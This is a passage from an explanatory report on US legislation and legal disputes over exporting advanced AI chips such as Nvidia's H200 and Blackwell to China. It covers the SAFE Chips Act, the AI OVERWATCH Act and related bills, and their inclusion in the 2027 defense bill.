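Critics, including a group of House members in a September 2025 letter (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025), invoked both against the 15% share of H20 sales. Kendler, a former official who is now a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process (*US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions*, 2025).

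Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the share by saying that these chips raised no national security concern, according to Fortune's *There's a small problem with Trump's export deal with Nvidia and AMD* (2025). That may explain why the government allowed the sales, but it doesn't answer the constitutional objection. Reason's *Trump administration plans to tax more American companies on overseas sales* (2025) contains a better defense, which is that the H20 was made mainly in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ship it to China without exporting it from an American state.

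The 25% charge on the H200 is formally separate from the export license because it is an import duty under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. But it also means the chips ship to China from the United States, so the defense that worked best for the H20 revenue share is weaker for the H200.

#### Is the H200 duty legal?

When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the H200 arrangement in March 2026, no court had ruled on it, and the agency treated three questions as open.

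Section 232 lets a President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court allowed license fees under the law in 1976 and confirmed in February 2026 that it authorizes duties. But the H200 duty exempts almost every domestic use, so it may do little to reduce American dependence on foreign chips, the threat the administration cited. The chips probably wouldn't enter the country if BIS didn't require them to be tested in the United States. Defenders can reply that the duty could still apply to some chips for American use, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips domestically.

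The second question is whether an import duty can be a fee "in connection with" an export license. No court appears to have interpreted those words. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government only moved payment from the licensing office to customs. Dong works for a group that brings legal challenges over technology safety. The duty and the new license policy appeared within a day of each other, which supports Dong's argument.

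In Export Clause cases, the Supreme Court has judged taxes by their effect rather than their name. It struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened the act of exporting. It allowed a general income tax on a company that mainly exported, because the tax applied to everyone. The H200 duty looks more like the taxes the Court rejected, since it falls mostly or entirely on chips bound for China. The government could charge exporters for a service such as testing, but the fee should be based on the cost of the service rather than, as here, the value of the chips.

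Critics seem to have the stronger argument on the license fee and the Export Clause, but the result is hard to predict because there has been no ruling on ECRA's wording. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) reports that in December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's general counsel had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal and that the company used a workaround for the H200. Meeks is a political opponent describing a private legal opinion.

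#### Who could challenge it?

Nvidia pays the duty but has little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for its records and didn't ask the court to stop the arrangement.

Dong argues that many others could sue, including cloud companies that lose Chinese customers and American buyers who face higher chip prices. California might also have a case, because it taxes Nvidia's income, which falls if the company absorbs the duty. ECRA blocks most ordinary lawsuits against BIS, but Dong argues that judges can still hear a claim that officials broke a clear and specific prohibition. The Congressional Research Service was less sure that anyone outside the arrangement would have the right to sue.

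Unless a court challenge succeeds, Congress will in practice decide whether such charges continue. It could amend ECRA or Section 232 to forbid them or authorize them, but it couldn't authorize an export tax, which the Constitution prohibits. The SAFE Chips Act doesn't mention payments. It would end new H200 licenses, which would remove most of the reason for the duty, but the government could still try to charge for sales of the H20.

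## What happened to the bill?

The SAFE Chips Act never reached a vote. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee on 4 December 2025, and six months later that was still the last recorded action. By then several sponsors had moved to another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which reuses the SAFE Chips Act's limits on computing speed but lets officials license some chips above them. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put a version of that act into the annual defense bill. According to press reports, that version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but let the Commerce Department license the H200.

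### S. 3374 in the Banking Committee

The SAFE Chips Act gained four cosponsors in its first weeks. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists them as Republicans Jim Banks of Indiana and Dan Sullivan of Alaska, and Democrats Tim Kaine of Virginia and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat. By 20 December 2025, Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3374* page included all four among the bill's ten sponsors, five from each party.

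No House member appears to have introduced a matching bill. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3374* page listed none as of June 2026. In December 2025, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the nearest equivalent, a bill to prohibit sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200. The committee had not taken it up by late January 2026.

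The SAFE Chips Act probably stalled for two reasons. First, a committee's chairman largely controls which bills it votes on, and Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, did not publicly back stricter chip controls until a year later. Second, President Trump approved H200 sales four days after the senators introduced the bill. The bill would have reversed that decision, so Republicans could no longer present it as writing Trump's policy into law.

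The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, announced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) on 19 December 2025. The bill treats advanced chips somewhat like weapons. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast said Congress should oversee sales of these chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales."

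The committee approved the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes two thresholds in the approved version. Exporters would need a license for chips above the lower threshold, and Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution. Commerce would have to refuse sales of chips above the higher threshold to China and other countries of concern.

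The ban on the strongest chips was part of a bipartisan deal. It would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Committee Democrats supported the bill after Mast added the ban, according to Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026).

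Members disagreed about the H200 despite the lopsided vote. The committee rejected, along party lines, an amendment from Rhode Island Democrat Gabe Amo that would have declared H200 sales to China a danger to national security. Meeks said he wished the bill had prohibited those sales directly, but he accepted a version that would delay them and let Congress review them.

Congress would also rarely succeed in blocking a license, because the President could veto a joint resolution against a sale that the administration had approved. In 2019, both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. A review period might still discourage some sales by making them public before they happened.

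California Republican Darrell Issa, who voted present, objected that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator, a job he said it did badly. He also worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would delay chip production, and suggested moving the review to the beginning.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill and shared a social media post arguing that it would weaken Trump's position against China and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but that he himself advised against it. Two other Republicans on the committee said that opponents were paying people to attack the bill online.

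The administration's position was less clear than Sacks's. Mast said officials had given technical help with the amended text, including a provision that would let the White House add countries to the bill's list. Such help is routine and is not an endorsement. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who largely decides what the full House votes on, had taken no position at that point.

### The Senate version

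Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on 30 April 2026 with Tom Cotton, Jeanne Shaheen, Pete Ricketts and Nevada Democrat Catherine Cortez Masto. Cotton, Shaheen and Ricketts were original sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act, and Cortez Masto was the only one of the six who had not sponsored it.

The sponsors again promoted their bill as support for the President. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) described it as writing into law Trump's ban on selling the most capable chips to adversaries. This time the description was more accurate, because the bill would not rule out the H200 sales that Trump had approved.

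The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) shares much of its wording with the SAFE Chips Act. Both bills would add a section 1758A to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and exempt chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The table compares the two bills as introduced.

| Provision | SAFE Chips Act (S. 3374) | AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Chips that BIS lists under 3A090 or 4A090, similar products, and chips that meet any of six numerical tests | The same listed products and computing limits, but a lower memory limit of 1,400 GB/s instead of 4,100; excludes central processing units |
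| Outright bans | All covered chips | Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more; chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more; and chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meet the SAFE Chips Act's computing limits |
| Temporary ban | None | All covered chips, until 14 days after Commerce sends Congress a strategy on AI |
| Existing licenses | Not mentioned | Canceled |
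| Congressional review | A briefing before Commerce changes the limits | At least 30 days' notice before Commerce approves any license |
| Trusted US companies | No exemption | Exempt from the main license requirements for chips they keep under their own control in most countries |
| When limits may change | 30 months after enactment, with a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee | 24 months after Commerce submits the strategy, with a majority vote of another interagency committee |
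| Countries | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The same four, Cuba, and any other country under a US arms embargo that the Secretary of State designates |

The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule uses the same 21,000 limit, and officials review applications for chips below it case by case. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a performance density of about 19.4, so it is below both of the AI OVERWATCH Act's limits for older chips.

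Newer chips would face much stricter rules. If Nvidia launched a data-center chip for China in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000, less than a third of the H200's, Commerce would have to refuse every application to sell it, though it could still approve sales of the H200. The provision would stop companies from designing a series of new chips for China, as Nvidia did after the 2022 and 2023 controls. Chinese buyers could legally buy only older models, which would fall further behind as American chips improved.

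The Senate text sets no end date for these bans. Officials could loosen them by changing the limits, but only after the waiting period and only if the change would not harm national security.

#### How Commerce could approve an H200 sale

Under S. 4456 as introduced, Commerce would have to send two congressional committees a copy of each application and the proposed license, naming the buyer and the number of chips. It would then have to wait at least 30 days before approving the sale, or 60 days if it sent the notice between 10 July and 7 September, a period that includes the summer recess.

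Commerce would also have to certify several things about the sale:

- the buyer had never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, did not do so now and would not do so in the future, and the license had enforceable ways to ensure this;
- the sale would not reduce the supply of chips or major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, for American users;
- it would not harm the American lead over China in installed computing power;
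- it would not harm national security.

Read literally, these conditions could block almost every H200 sale, because even a small order adds to China's computing power and slightly reduces the American lead. Large Chinese technology companies might also fail the test on military support. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Mast called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies." Commerce had licensed H200 sales to both by May.

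An administration that wanted to allow sales could read the conditions more loosely, arguing, for example, that 10,000 chips were too few to affect the American lead. The Senate version as introduced has no special procedure for blocking a license, so Congress would have to object through hearings or pass a separate law.

#### The strategy that would end the temporary ban

S. 4456 would require Commerce to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" with other departments. Until two weeks after Congress received the strategy, Commerce would have to refuse every application for a covered chip within one business day. The bill sets no deadline for it, so a department that wanted to resume sales would have good reason to finish the strategy quickly.

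For example, if Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2026 and Commerce submitted the strategy on 1 March 2027, the temporary ban would end on 15 March. Commerce could notify Congress of an H200 application that day and approve it on 14 April at the earliest. Commerce could not change the technical limits until 1 March 2029, about six weeks into the next President's term.

The strategy would have to address some of the main disputes about a ban. Officials would have to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. They would also have to compare Chinese chip production with that of the United States and its allies. As far as possible, they would have to calculate what China's AI capabilities would be if it used only chips made with Chinese equipment.

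Canceling existing licenses could have had the largest short-term effect. Unlike the SAFE Chips Act, S. 4456 as introduced would have ended Nvidia's existing licenses, including those for the ten Chinese companies approved to buy H200s. Nvidia or its partners would then have needed new licenses to sell the roughly 600,000 chips that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026.

#### Trusted American companies

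Unlike the SAFE Chips Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act would also make some exports easier. An American cloud company could apply for "trusted" status and then send chips to its own data centers in most foreign countries without separate licenses. The exemption would not cover China or any other country under a US arms embargo.

To qualify for the exemption, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10%, check its customers, and either submit to annual audits or attest that it was complying. The exemption addressed a common industry complaint that controls aimed at China slow sales to friendly countries. It also gave cloud companies a reason to support a bill that chipmakers might oppose.

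### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

Supporters combined the AI OVERWATCH Act with two other bills during 2026. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling, which the SAFE Chips Act does not try to prevent. Rocco explained in July, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, that the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. By December, the reported version would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

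For example, if a seller shipped 5,000 chips to Malaysia and some began reporting locations in China, officials would learn of a possible diversion without inspecting the data center. Tracking would not detect a Chinese company renting the chips remotely, because the chips would still be in Malaysia.

The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, including those from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Controls on finished chips do not stop Chinese factories from making more chips themselves, so the MATCH Act would affect how long China stayed dependent on American chips. It would also be costly for some foreign companies. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

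### How the bills entered the defense bill

The campaign to add chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027 was under way by June. On 17 June, a coalition organized by the advocacy group FDD Action wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) asked for five measures, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and limits on Chinese companies' remote access to American computing power. Late that month, Mast submitted the text of his bill to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the full House can consider.

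In mid-July, the three bills were included in the Senate's planned manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble for a single vote. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators. It also reported that many technology companies opposed each of the bills.

The AI OVERWATCH Act had changed considerably by then. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) described an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. The Senate bill had proposed a ban with no end date, and the House committee had approved a two-year ban.

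The conditions for licensing weaker chips had changed too. According to Banks's summary, Commerce would have to certify that a sale would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorized people remote access. These conditions closely resemble those in the January 2026 rule, and Banks said the act would codify that rule's controls, which let Commerce approve H200 sales. The summary did not mention the stricter certifications on China's military and the American lead in computing power, the cancellation of existing licenses, or the exemption for trusted companies, though a short summary could omit provisions that were still in the text.

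The manager's amendment was still a proposal. On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed.

Conservative groups meanwhile pressed House Republicans to accept the three measures. American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Scalise on 27 August (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). In their letter, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (Foundation for American Innovation), they noted that all three bills had passed House committees by large bipartisan majorities. They also cited Trump's AI Action Plan,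 as both sides had done in the debate over the SAFE Chips Act.

Other conservatives wanted Congress to leave chip controls out of the defense bill. In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that a bill without them would protect American technology while sparing the AI chip industry.

### The December 2026 hearing

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling and Nvidia's compliance with export controls. A year earlier, he had met privately with only the committee's Republicans.

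Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought would divert them there. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, in June 2025 because Nvidia's staff got the impression during inspections that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked Huang about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and he said he had never given her confidential information.

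Warren accused Huang of lying when he said Nvidia had no evidence of chips being diverted. Huang denied lying and said he still believed Megaspeed had not sent chips to China. Warren also asked whether Nvidia had understated the risk of military use in its license applications. Huang said Nvidia had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

At the hearing, Scott called for tighter controls. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said, according to Hendrix's transcript. That morning, he had endorsed adding the chip measures to the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that this was the first time he had signaled support for them.

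Scott's approval removed an important obstacle because his committee oversees export controls. According to Faisal, who drew on Bloomberg's reporting, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's consent.

#### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia appears to have stopped opposing the legislation. In 2025 it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, Banks's earlier measure, with help from the White House. At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill, then asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. The exchange suggests that Nvidia had told Congress it now supported some form of the measure, but leaves unclear which provisions it accepted.

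Nvidia had also begun to adopt some of what the bills would require. On 30 November, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. This tracking resembles the monitoring in the Chip Security Act.

The reported version would also cost Nvidia little in the short term, since the company had already stopped shipping H200s to China and had no permission to sell Blackwells there. Nvidia may have seen accepting an 18-month ban on those chips as an easy way to improve its standing with Congress during the Megaspeed investigation.

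#### The White House

The White House's position on the 2026 package was less clear than its opposition to the GAIN AI Act had been. In January, Sacks opposed the House bill while other officials were helping Mast draft it. As of mid-July, the administration had not publicly stated its views on the three bills. Faisal's account of the December agreement mentions neither a White House endorsement nor a veto threat.

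The reported terms would be easier for Trump to accept than the SAFE Chips Act. They match his stated refusal to sell China Nvidia's best chips, and they would leave his H200 decision in place and let officials reconsider Blackwell sales while he was still in office. But he could not offer Blackwells in negotiations with China during the ban.

### What negotiators had reportedly agreed

Negotiators had not published the final defense bill as of 4 December 2026, so its exact terms could not be checked. Faisal reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. He did not say whether Congress would act by joint resolution, as in the House version, or only receive advance notice.

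The words "at least" leave some doubt about whether the ban would expire automatically or continue until Commerce took some further step. Banks's July summary omitted them and gave the period as 18 months. Even if the ban expired, Commerce could keep refusing licenses under its ordinary powers, but the law would no longer require it to.

If Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until 18 June 2028, seven months before his term ends. If the SAFE Chips Act had been signed on the same day, its limits could not have changed until 18 June 2029.

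The next table shows how each version would treat the main chips. The last column is based on press reports and could change with the final text.

| Chip | SAFE Chips Act | AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the Senate | Defense bill, as reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Probably legal with a license | License possible after certification and notice to Congress | Probably the same as the H200 |
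| Nvidia H200 | Barred | License possible after certification and notice to Congress | License possible after a 30-day review |
| Nvidia B30A and B300 | Barred | Barred with no end date | Barred for at least 18 months |
| A new data-center chip with a TPP of 5,000 | Barred | Barred with no end date | Unclear |

If the final text kept the Senate bill's rule for new chips (the last row), Nvidia could not replace the H200 with another chip for China that exceeded the SAFE Chips Act's computing limits. If negotiators removed the rule, Nvidia could design a new chip just below the Blackwell ban and apply to sell it there.

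The reported package also goes beyond the SAFE Chips Act in some ways. It includes limits on remote access that Senator Dave McCormick, one of the act's original sponsors, supported. A later administration would find these limits harder to undo than BIS's November rule. The package would also add the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements and the MATCH Act's equipment controls.

Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act as well. The reported version would make companies such as ASML seek American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning them from doing so. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls with American ones.

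Bloomberg expected the negotiators to release the defense bill within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it, before any of the chip measures became law.
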